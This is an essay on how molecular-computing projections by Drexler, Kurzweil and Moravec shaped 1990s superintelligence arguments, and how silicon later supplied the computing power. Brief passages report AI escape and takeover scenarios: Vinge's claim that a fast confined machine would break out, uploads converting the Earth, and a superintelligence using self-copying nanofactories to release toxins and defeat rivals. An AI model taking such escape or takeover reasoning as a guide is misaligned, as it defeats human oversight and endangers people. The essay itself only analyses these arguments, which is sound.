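Errors in the same direction multiply. With passive cooling, the extra friction and ten instructions for each signal, a cubic centimetre would provide the computing power of about half a brain. With a megawatt of cooling and the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, it would provide that of ten billion brains. Half a brain would still have been far beyond any computer of the 1990s, so even under pessimistic assumptions the hardware would be very powerful if someone could build it, although the factor of a million would not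 hold.

### Kurzweil's cubic inch

Kurzweil made a larger claim for carbon nanotubes in Businessweek's *Man and Machine Become One* (1999), where he said that a one-inch cube of nanotube circuitry would have about a billion times the computing capacity of a human brain. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, so the cube would perform 2 × 10^25. A cubic inch is 16.4 cubic centimetres, so each cubic centimetre would do about 1,200 times as much as the same volume of Drexler's rod logic.

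Faster switching could account for most of this. Kurzweil told Edge that the brain's electrochemical signalling is ten million times slower than electronics. He estimated the brain's computing speed from 10^14 connections, each performing 200 calculations a second. If electronic connections ran ten million times as fast, the cube would need 10^16 of them, a hundred times as many as the brain has. Each could occupy a space about 118 nanometres across, which is ample room for molecular circuits.

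The heat would be much harder to deal with. If each calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the cube would give off 57 kilowatts. If each calculation took a single switching event at 100 kT, the estimate Seet cites for ordinary transistors, the cube would give off about 8 megawatts, five times what Drexler's cooling could remove from that volume. A useful calculation takes many switching events, and with a thousand per calculation the heat would reach 8 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Kurzweil's billion therefore needs reversible logic or something close to it, as well as nanotubes.

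He told Businessweek that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, and that a machine would also need the right organisation and software. He expected to get these by scanning the brain in detail, partly with millions of tiny robots travelling through its capillaries. The robots, like the computing capacity, would need molecular manufacturing.

### Moravec's brains and bits

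Moravec relied less on any particular device. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He extended the trend in computing power per dollar to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 computer would do so by 2030. By this estimate, Drexler's cubic centimetre would equal 100 million brains. Moravec had raised his estimate to 10^14 by the time he published *Robot* (1999), so the same hardware would equal only ten million.

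*Robot* also contains a much more extreme calculation, based on the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For matter with the size and mass of a human body, the limit is about 10^45 bits. Moravec allowed 10^15 bits for a human mind and concluded that the same matter could in principle store a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times a human mind's capacity.

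The multiplication is correct, but it has little to do with molecular computing. Freitas's mechanical registers, filling the volume of a human body, would store about 7 × 10^23 bits, less than a billion-trillionth of Moravec's figure. Drexler had described parts and estimated their friction, whereas Moravec used a bound that no known kind of device comes near. His result shows only that this one law of physics does not rule out such a machine.

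### Planets and stars

Others assumed roughly Drexler's technology but imagined using much more of it. Anders Sandberg, then a doctoral student in Stockholm, studied planet-sized computers, often called Jupiter brains, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist, proposed surrounding a star with shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

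Bradbury's figure of about 10^42 operations a second follows almost directly from *Nanosystems*. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 10^16 instructions per second per watt, its whole output would support about 4 × 10^42 instructions a second. At 10^15 instructions per second per brain, that is equivalent to some 10^27 brains. The estimate relies on the efficiency calculated for the sugar cube, so any doubts about that efficiency apply here too.

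Bostrom later quoted 10^42 operations per second as an estimate for a computer with the mass of a large planet. At Drexler's efficiency it would need 10^26 watts, and a sphere as large as Jupiter would have to reach about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate that much heat. Its builders would therefore have to spread the material over a far larger area, as Bradbury proposed, or use reversible logic.

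Signals also take longer to cross a larger computer, a constraint Sandberg took seriously. Light needs about half a second to cross a sphere as wide as Jupiter, which would feel like more than five days to a mind running a million times as fast as a human one. Crossing a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit takes about 1,000 seconds, which would feel like 32 years to the same mind. A computer that large could not work as a single fast mind, though it could house a vast number of them.

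## How the hardware projections entered arguments for superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that once something became more intelligent than humans, progress would be so fast and strange that existing ideas about the future would fail. He called this event the Singularity. Hanson, an economist, organised a debate about it in 1998, which he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were interested in radical technologies.

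On 8 September, Bostrom argued on the list that a singularity could happen even if nobody worked out how to write superintelligent software. His argument relied directly on Drexler's mechanical computer.

### The nanotech-uploading argument

Bostrom's argument has these steps:

1. Engineers build a general-purpose assembler in the first half of the 21st century.
2. They use it to make uploads of people.
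3. They also use it to build computers that can run uploads at high speed. Drexler's sugar-cube design would have a million times the processing power of a human brain.
4. The best human minds run on these computers, and each experiences more than two thousand years in a day.
5. In that time, the uploads almost certainly design better machines, such as electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers.
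6. The uploads control a molecular laboratory themselves, so they do not have to wait for humans to carry out experiments.
7. Given enough raw materials, they build larger and faster computers to run on, and machines to collect more materials. All this can take less than 24 hours.
8. If they choose, they quickly turn the Earth into more computers and launch vehicles for self-copying space probes.

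Bostrom concluded that the singularity might come before uploading but would come "no later".

### Copying a brain

Bostrom gave no reasons in the post for expecting an assembler by 2050, and nobody has built one. An assembler would also not be enough for the second step. A month earlier, Bostrom (1998) had told the list that uploading meant scanning the brain's synapses and running the same computations on a computer. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* describes a method, suggested by Merkle and others, in which tiny machines take a frozen brain apart and record the position of every neuron and synapse. The simulation would also have to reproduce how each type of neuron behaves, which a map of positions does not show.

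Members of the list disagreed about how hard uploading would be. Clemmensen (1998) thought it needed much more computing power and major advances in neurophysiology, and that nanotechnology was a much easier problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) thought uploading would never happen, because it required nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would already have used it to reduce the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo".

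McCluskey (1998) replied that Merkle had sketched a way to upload people with almost no new technology, and that the main thing missing was money. A later message to the list quotes the sketch's conclusion that researchers could map the structure of a human brain with technology available in 10 to 20 years, special-purpose hardware and about $1 billion. The forecast was optimistic. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about a millionth as many neurons as a human one.

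### Running the copy

The claim of two thousand years in a day depends on a speedup of a million. Using Bostrom's figure for simulating individual neurons, the speedup would be only 10,000. In a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a project to simulate 10,000 neurons in more detail on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. He estimated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Drexler's sugar cube could then run an upload at only 50 times normal speed, and a day would feel like seven weeks. Scaling Blue Brain's figure up to the 10^11 neurons in Bostrom's original paper gives 2.3 × 10^20 operations a second, which would let the cube run an upload at about four times normal speed.

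Moss (1998), who answered Bostrom on the list two days later, suspected that a conventional computer could not run an upload properly at all, because he thought chaos played an important role in the brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones, so a simulation soon departs from the original. But an upload does not need to have exactly the thoughts the original brain would have had, just as a weather model can produce realistic weather without predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Moss's objection would be serious only if thinking depended on details too fine for any practical simulation.

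Moss also doubted that one person, even with unlimited time, could recreate the achievements of a society. Bostrom wrote of running several brains, but a sugar cube could run only one at a million times normal speed. His 1997 paper says that designing a new chip took about 400 engineers. If 400 uploads shared a cube, each would run at 2,500 times normal speed and experience nearly seven years in a day. That might well be enough time to design a better computer. If each brain needed 10^17 ops, the uploads would experience only 25 days in a day.

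Sharing the cube would also avoid a problem with very long lives. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At Bostrom's speed, a single upload would reach that age in a day or two.

### Experiments that take real time

The philosopher Max More objected that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected physical changes to take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence.

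Bostrom's argument assumes this exception. His uploads have their own laboratory, and molecular machinery is fast because its parts are small. Drexler's assembler arm would perform about a million operations a second, so an upload running a million times as fast as a human would see it perform about one a second. Placing the 1,400 pairs of carbon atoms in one interlock would seem to the upload to take about 23 minutes.

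Larger objects would seem to the upload to take much longer. A single arm would need an hour and a half to build a block the size of Drexler's sample processor, or about 170 years for the upload. Many arms working together would be faster, but even Drexler's proposed factory, with its enormous number of devices, would take about an hour to make a kilogram of products, or 114 years for the upload. The uploads could therefore test small parts quickly, but they would have to rely heavily on simulation for large machines because they would have very few chances in a day to build one, find its faults and build a better one.

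### Power for the expansion

If the factory could copy itself every hour, one kilogram would grow to about 17,000 tonnes after 24 doublings in a day. Drexler's figures therefore allow growth on this scale within Bostrom's 24 hours, provided that a working factory and its raw materials are there at the start.

Electricity would run out sooner. A rod-logic computer the size of a sugar cube would use 100 kilowatts. If the factories made computers as dense as diamond, the total mass after 17 doublings would be about 130 tonnes, or 37 million of these computers. Running them would take about 3.7 terawatts, slightly more than the world's average electricity generation today.

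Turning the Earth into such computers would make little sense. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, could power a cube of rod logic only about 106 metres wide. Another energy source would not help, because the planet would still have to get rid of the heat. The uploads would first need far more efficient hardware, such as nearly reversible computers. Bostrom expected the uploads to improve on Drexler's design, but he did not say how much less energy the new machines would use.

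### Would the singularity come "no later" than uploading?

Bostrom's conclusion does not follow if uploading comes before fast molecular computers. In his argument, assemblers both scan the brain and build the computer, so uploading and fast molecular computers arrive together. If McCluskey was right that conventional technology could do the scanning, the first upload might run on silicon. In his 1997 paper, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10^17 ops between 2015 and 2024, enough by his estimate to run one upload at normal speed. That upload would do one person's work and would not transform the world within a day, so the singularity could come years after uploading.

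The 24 hours also leave out preparation time, since ordinary people would have to design the sugar-cube computer and the brain scanner, both complex machines, before the first upload could start work. In his comments for Hanson's debate, Bostrom wrote that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because complex machines would be so hard to design that most things would not be products of nanotechnology for several years. Vinge agreed that progress would eventually level off without superintelligence.

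A weaker version of the conclusion is more plausible. If people have a working upload, computers that run it thousands of times faster than a brain, and an automated molecular factory, very rapid change could follow even if nobody understands intelligence. Yudkowsky called this a "least-case" argument, meaning that it describes the minimum to expect. Drexler had similarly used rod logic as a lower bound on what computers could do. But Bostrom's lower bound holds only if all the technologies work, and he gave a date only for the first of them.

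Hanson did not answer the argument during the debate because he thought Vinge had rejected it. Vinge replied that he had not rejected it. Vinge thought uploading had a special virtue because it avoided most people's reasons for believing that machine intelligence was impossible.

### What speed could replace

Bostrom could treat speed as a substitute for better thinking because of the projected hardware. He called a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a human brain a weak superintelligence. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a strong form that would also think in better ways. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand subjective years, would ever reach a human insight. Bostrom's uploads start from a better position, because human minds already do science and engineering. But the dog example shows that what a sped-up mind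 can do still depends on its abilities at normal speed.

Bostrom noted that scanning a brain with nanotechnology, an approach he called "science-fiction-like", would also require no insight into how higher-level thinking works. A programmer would need to know how neurons behave and connect, but not how a mind makes a plan or understands a sentence.

Fast hardware also made the predicted transition to superintelligence sudden. In the 1997 paper, weak superintelligence arrives gradually as chips improve. An AI that matches a human becomes twice as fast after 18 months, and several more doublings give it a clear advantage. At that pace, a millionfold speedup, which is about 20 doublings, would take 30 years. Bostrom used a slower rate in his 2000 paper and predicted that AIs could be more than a hundred times as fast as humans within 14 years of matching them. In the nanotech-uploading argument,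 uploads are a million times as fast as humans from the first day.

Drexler had described a sudden change in *Engines of Creation* without relying on uploads. He distinguished technical AI, which would solve engineering problems, from social AI, which would converse and behave like a person. In his view, rapid progress required only technical AI. Engineers would use automated design systems to develop assemblers, which would build much faster computers to run those systems. The faster systems would then design better assemblers.

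Drexler's version of the argument requires software that can do engineering, even if it is poor at everything else, while Bostrom's requires a detailed copy of a brain. Neither existed yet. In both versions, the assembler makes the feedback much faster, because without one a design system would have to wait for ordinary factories to build its next computer.

### Forecasts that did not need molecular hardware

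Most of the best-known forecasts relied less on molecular hardware. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware rather than on any particular device. He listed four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. Better computers would help with the first three.

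At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. But a minority thought that a single neuron might do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave existing computers ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge wrote that in that case, the Singularity might never happen.

Vinge cited Drexler mainly on how far technology might advance and on safety. Drexler thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and still use its results. Vinge disagreed, and asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who thought a million times more slowly. A week for the captors would feel like 19,000 years to the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge thus used the millionfold speed advantage to argue about control as well as progress.

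*Pattern Identity* quotes a passage from Hanson's 1994 work on uploads in which he imagined them with human-shaped bodies 7 millimetres tall, moving and thinking 260 times as fast as people and using 16 watts each. These figures are consistent with Drexler's rod logic, which at 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per second per watt would run a brain of 10^15 operations per second at about 270 times normal speed on 16 watts.

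Hanson also considered the heat. Bodies that small would each have about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, which would have to reach roughly 1,800 K to radiate 16 watts. They would glow in air, and Hanson compared them to Tinkerbell, the fairy in *Peter Pan*, but water would keep them cooler. He thought one tower block could house billions of them with enough power and cooling, but each billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output of more than a dozen large power stations.

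Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a smaller part. In a 1996 message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he described the enhancement of intelligence as far more powerful than the material wealth that nanotechnology might bring. His essay *Staring into the Singularity*, from the same year, assumed that computers would match humans in about 2035 and then take over the work of improving computers. If the researchers need two years of their own time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

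2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

On this model, computing power becomes infinite after four years. No physical machine can become infinitely fast, and in 1998 Yudkowsky said he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback. Hanson pointed out that the number of people working on computers had grown greatly without shortening the doubling time in proportion, so there was little reason to expect faster researchers to shorten it that way.

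In the same exchange, Yudkowsky estimated that with hardware equal to one brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. The AI would not need molecular hardware, but he relied on Drexler's work to argue that it could soon have much faster machines.

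Bostrom's own forecasts of specific dates relied little on nanotechnology. The 1997 paper mentions it only in a note. The 2000 paper starts from IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer, which was due to perform 10^15 operations a second in about 2005. Assuming that speed doubled every two years, Bostrom expected the best computer to reach 10^17 operations a second before 2019. The paper mentions nanotechnology only as one possible way to obtain the software.

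| Forecast | Source of computing power | What depended on molecular technology |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | molecular circuits | millionfold speed and very fast manufacturing |
| Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | falling price of computing | nothing before computers match the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | general hardware trend | nothing |
| Hanson, 1994 | very small computers | tiny uploads with fast bodies |
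| Yudkowsky, 1996 | hardware trend, then AI researchers | nothing |
| Bostrom, 1997 and 2000 | Moore's law | one possible route to the software |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Drexler's sugar cube | scanning, speed, experiments and expansion |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | silicon, then replacements such as nanotubes | growth after about 2020 and brain-scanning robots |

If molecular hardware proved impossible, Vinge's and Moravec's predicted dates could still hold as long as ordinary chips kept improving. Kurzweil would need another successor to silicon and another way to scan the brain. Nearly all of Bostrom's 1998 argument would fail, because without the assembler his uploads would have no sugar-cube-sized computer to run on and no molecular laboratory.

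### The software objection

The most common objection at the time was that faster hardware does not produce intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in Hanson's debate, wrote that if researchers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

Vinge imagined a future in which this objection had proved correct. He suggested, partly as a joke, that a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" might limit the effectiveness of software to the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Using base 10, a millionfold improvement in hardware, from 10^14 to 10^20 ops, would raise effectiveness from 14 to 20, an increase of less than 50%. Vinge stressed that he did not claim this as a real law and had not defined effectiveness. But he considered failure to manage complex software the most likely reason the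 Singularity might not happen.

Uploading was one proposed way to obtain the software, because it would copy software that already worked. Bostrom's 1997 paper suggested that a machine could instead learn as a child does, given a suitable initial structure, good learning rules and plenty of sensory input. He cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. In one experiment, researchers connected visual inputs to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and that region became sensitive to visual features. If a few general learning rules can organise most of the cortex, programmers do not have to write each ability separately. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists might learn enough in about fifteen years.

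Bostrom also argued that weak hardware explained AI's earlier failures. He quoted Moravec, who wrote that AI programs had been stuck for decades at about a million instructions a second, a speed he considered comparable to that of an insect's brain. Computers were getting cheaper, but research budgets fell just as fast, so researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their machines became much more powerful only in the 1990s, passing 100 million instructions a second in 1997. This history makes the earlier failures weak evidence about what AI could do on better hardware, but it does not show that better hardware would be enough.

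Hanson objected to the inference that fast minds would lead to explosive growth. Faster thinking makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster afterwards. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones may be harder even for better minds. Bostrom accepted in 2000 that AI research might have diminishing returns and saw no clear way to predict whether it would. Anders Sandberg doubted that one group could suddenly pull far ahead, because others would be working on the same technologies and have their own prototypes.

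### When AI invents the nanotechnology

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom still held that mature molecular nanotechnology could make uploading possible. He added that people might then improve an upload's structure to create strong superintelligence. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

More recent arguments often reverse the order, with superintelligence coming before nanotechnology. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Its online supplement *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* treats nanotechnology as something a superintelligent AI would probably invent. The supplement also estimates that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing computers, without molecular hardware.

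Drexler's calculations are still a lower bound in this version. According to the supplement, he and Merkle later calculated 10,000 times less heat per operation for a reversible design. The design appears to be helical logic, which would run at 1 K. Including the energy needed for ideal refrigeration reduces its advantage over Drexler's interlock to about 40-fold.

The supplement describes a more dangerous use of nanotechnology than building computers. Self-copying factories would double in number every hour and could release a lethal toxin worldwide. The supplement also cites a calculation by Freitas that machines running on sunlight and air could black out the sky in less than three days. An AI that developed such technology a few months before its competitors could use it to defeat all of them.

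This argument depends on how quickly an AI could solve the chemistry. The supplement describes the problem as mostly "a cognitive challenge" and predicts that testing would not take long. CBN's researchers had to try different surfaces and tools before they could control their reactions. An AI might predict such results more accurately and so avoid many failed experiments, but it would still have to make its first tools with existing laboratory equipment, which does not run at molecular speed.

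Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their main argument on nanotechnology. They write in the supplement that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without it, and in the book's takeover story, the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom.

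## How silicon supplied the computing power instead

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of 1997 to reach its physical limit in about 2007. Processor speeds did hit a limit slightly before then, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers fitted more transistors onto each chip and customers bought more chips.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For thirty years, chip makers had followed a rule, published in 1974 by Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM, that let them make chips faster and denser without making them hotter. If an engineer halves the voltage and every dimension of a transistor, the capacitance C also halves, so the switching energy, which is proportional to CV², falls to an eighth. Four times as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch twice as often. The heat from each square centimetre therefore stays the same (1/8 × 4 × 2 = 1).

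The rule failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor running at a lower voltage needs a lower threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises leakage about tenfold, even in an ideal transistor. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) explains that designers could no longer reduce the threshold in proportion to the transistor's size, and the extra heat then limited clock speeds. At a constant voltage, halving the dimensions only halves the switching energy, and the heat per square centimetre rises fourfold unless the clock slows down.

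Processors ran at about 300 MHz in 1997. In late 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and released a 3.8 GHz version instead. It then began putting two processors on each chip. The fastest desktop chips have since reached only about 6 GHz. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

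Leakage was also getting worse because the insulating layer under the gate had become about five atoms thick. Reed had warned about this problem, among others, in 2000. In 2007, the year Bostrom had named, Intel replaced the silicon dioxide in this layer with a hafnium compound that could do the same job in a thicker layer. In 2012 it began selling chips with FinFETs, transistors whose channel is an upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Since 2022 some manufacturers have wrapped the gate all the way around the channel.

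These changes greatly reduced leakage. In the early 2000s, the chip industry predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that it accounted for less than 2 percent. They also calculate that leakage in the H100, a 2022 AI chip with 80 billion transistors, would waste about 520 watts with older transistors and about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs.

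### What became of Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom did not mention new insulators or new transistor shapes in 1997. The table shows what happened to the remedies he did list.

| Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sharper optical lithography, down to 130 nm lines | in use by 2001, and later pushed much further |
| Extreme ultraviolet light | in commercial chips since 2019 |
| X-rays | abandoned |
| Writing circuits with electron beams | used for making masks, too slow for mass production |
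| More layers | standard in memory, increasingly common in processors |
| 300 mm wafers | standard since the early 2000s |
| Much bigger chips that tolerate faults | on sale since 2019, but unusual |
| Gallium arsenide | used in radios and lasers, not in mainstream processors |
| Quantum transistors | not in commercial processors |
| Many processors working together | universal |

The successful remedies all kept silicon transistors. Bostrom's two proposals for replacing them, gallium arsenide and quantum transistors, were not widely adopted for computing. Manufacturers began using extreme ultraviolet light much later than they had hoped. Until then, they kept using ordinary 193-nanometre ultraviolet light and printed finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by exposing each layer several times.

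Bostrom thought that very large chips might tolerate faults through "evolvable hardware", circuits that adapt themselves. Cerebras, which makes a processor out of almost an entire wafer, solved the problem more simply by including spare processing units and routing signals around the faulty ones, much as Hewlett-Packard's Teramac did in the 1990s.

Parallelism was the most important reason silicon could supply the computing power. In a postscript from August 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene would get its speed from many processors rather than much faster ones. His proposal to measure progress by computing power per dollar therefore turned out to be sound.

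### When computers reached the brain's range

In the first half of 2005, Blue Gene/L became the first machine to pass 10^14 operations a second, and by October it had reached 2.6 × 10^14. In June 2018, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory became the first to pass 10^17 on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 two years earlier, but it reached only 0.93 × 10^17 on the test.

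| Target (ops) | Bostrom's dates | First machine | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | Summit | 2018 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (unrounded) | | Fugaku | 2020 |

Both of his forecasts were right. From December 1997 to June 2018, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two rates he had considered. IBM had expected Blue Gene to reach 10^15 operations per second in about 2005, but no computer did so until IBM's Roadrunner in 2008.

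Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get similar machines. In 2016 a laboratory could buy, for $129,000, a single box of graphics chips that performed 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could perform about 1.2 × 10^14, which fits Moravec's expectation that $1,000 would buy the power of a brain in the 2020s. However, both machines reached these speeds with 16-bit numbers, while Linpack uses 64-bit numbers.

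### Why a supercomputer's speed is not a count of brain operations

Linpack measures how many additions and multiplications a computer performs each second while solving a large set of equations. Bostrom's upper figure counts bits arriving at synapses. A 64-bit multiplication takes much more circuitry than handling a five-bit signal, so Linpack may understate a computer's capacity to simulate a brain.

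An AI chip's speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. NVIDIA lists its latest chip, Rubin, at 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second with 4-bit numbers but 3.3 × 10^13 with 64-bit numbers. The first figure is 350 times Moravec's estimate for the human brain, and the second is a third of it.

Linpack can also overstate a machine's usefulness, because it reuses each number many times after fetching it from memory. On a test that jumps around in memory more, Summit reached only about 3 × 10^15 operations a second, about 2 percent of its Linpack speed. A brain simulation would probably be closer to that test, because it would have to look up a synapse's strength for every signal.

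By Bostrom's figures, the brain has 5 × 10^14 synapses and handles 5 × 10^16 signals a second. If each signal takes one multiplication and one addition, three Rubin chips could do the resulting 10^17 operations a second. But storing five bits for each synapse would fill the memory of about 1,100 chips, and reading five bits for each signal would take the full memory bandwidth of about 1,600 chips.

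Fetching data also takes far more energy than computing with it. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (10^-15 joules), while fetching one bit from main memory uses about 5,000. At that rate, just reading the synapses would take 1.25 megawatts. AI companies reduce the energy used per request by processing many users' requests together, so that they read a network's stored values once for all of them. A simulation of a single brain could not save energy this way.

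### Silicon compared with the sugar cube

NVIDIA also gives figures for a reference design of a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. It would perform 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations a second, close to the 1.7 × 10^21 instructions a second that Drexler's design would execute in one cubic centimetre. Companies are planning data centres of similar size. A Japanese project that NVIDIA describes would use 27,500 of the chips, enough for almost 10^21 operations a second.

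| Hardware | Operation counted | Ops per joule | Ops per second per cm³ | Energy per op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin chip | 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 | 16 million kT |
| 100 MW data centre | 4-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^12 | 17 million kT |
| Human brain | 10^15 ops, assumed | 7 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^11 | 4 million kT |
| Rod logic, 1992 design | processor instruction | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 14,000 kT |

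The chip's efficiency figure assumes a power draw of 2.3 kilowatts, the higher of two figures given by the reference site AgentWiki. This is plausible, since the data centre has 2.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and networks. The chip's volume includes only its two main pieces of silicon, about 1.3 cubic centimetres, without memory or packaging. The data centre's volume includes only its racks, at about 1.5 cubic metres each. The brain uses 15 watts and has a volume of 1,300 cubic centimetres.

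Rod logic would still be about 1,100 times as efficient as the existing Rubin chip. The gap is almost five orders of magnitude per cubic centimetre of silicon and nine per cubic centimetre of rack. These figures probably understate rod logic's advantage, because one of Drexler's instructions can do far more than a 4-bit multiplication. For a single logic operation, Thornton's estimate for silicon is more than eight orders of magnitude above Drexler's for an interlock, which does not yet exist.

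Whether silicon has caught up with the brain in efficiency depends on how many operations a second the brain is estimated to perform. The brain would be half as efficient as the chip at 10^14 operations a second and about 450 times as efficient at 10^17.

### How much further silicon can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS processors. They assumed that a 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each using at least 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, and that every switch also charges a short wire. They sampled these ranges at random many times and found a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

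This limit is about 300 times Rubin's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the limit in about 22 years. They would then be within a factor of four of the 1992 rod-logic design in operations per joule, but not in operations per cubic centimetre. The estimate excludes reversible circuits, which could in principle be more efficient.

Wires may be harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, and Ho and colleagues think wires now account for most of the energy that chips use. According to *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026), most of the energy that AI systems use to access memory goes into wiring inside the package and the memory chips.

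Other estimates of the limit vary widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation and describes progress as already flattening. But by the figures above, Rubin uses only about 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, including power for memory, so the floor cannot apply to 4-bit arithmetic. Seet wrote in 2022 that transistors would reach their minimum energy of about 100 kT by 2030 if miniaturisation continued at the same rate. That date now looks much too early, since the most efficient gates in Ho and colleagues' survey used about 24,000 kT.

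Much of the recent improvement has come from using less precise numbers. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) lists precision, memory design and software among the changes that now have to make up for slower progress in transistors. With 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule, only 20 percent more than the company's H100 did four years earlier. Switching from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin almost nine times faster. Designers can make only a few more such cuts, because a number needs at least one bit.

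McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* that most processors run at around 1 volt, although transistors begin to switch near 25 millivolts. Running processors at about 0.1 volts would cut the switching energy a hundredfold. Engineers have avoided voltages this low because small manufacturing differences then make many gates unreliable.

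McCourt and colleagues simulated adders and multipliers at these voltages and found that the circuits worked much better than expected. A faulty gate produces a slightly weaker signal rather than getting stuck at 0 or 1, and the next healthy gate usually restores the signal. A circuit therefore fails only if a cluster of neighbouring gates is faulty. At the lowest voltage they tested, the cluster had to contain about eight gates. If one gate in a hundred is faulty, the chance that eight particular gates are all faulty is (1/100)^8, or 10^-16.

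They estimate that the method could cut the energy AI models use to answer requests by a factor of 10 to 100. Nobody has yet built a complete chip this way, and the simulations covered only steady signals. A real processor would also have to deal with leakage and random errors while signals change.

### Why the alternatives could not catch up

Silicon kept improving while rival technologies were being developed, so a rival had to beat the silicon chips available when it went on sale. Twenty-one years passed between the first nanotube transistors and the largest nanotube processor. At a doubling every 2.7 years, ordinary chips became about 200 times as efficient in that time.

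Silicon also had far more money behind it. Bostrom noted in 1997 that companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on chip research. Jones later thought that $15 million a year, less than a thousandth of that amount, would significantly expand work on atomically precise manufacturing. DeBenedictis wrote in 2004 that people often called the chip industry's official roadmap a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It began by extending Moore's law into the future, and teams of experts then marked in red every target that nobody yet knew how to meet. Chip makers depended on continued progress, so they paid to find ways to meet those targets.

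AI has increased the spending further. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that yearly investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, its researcher Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

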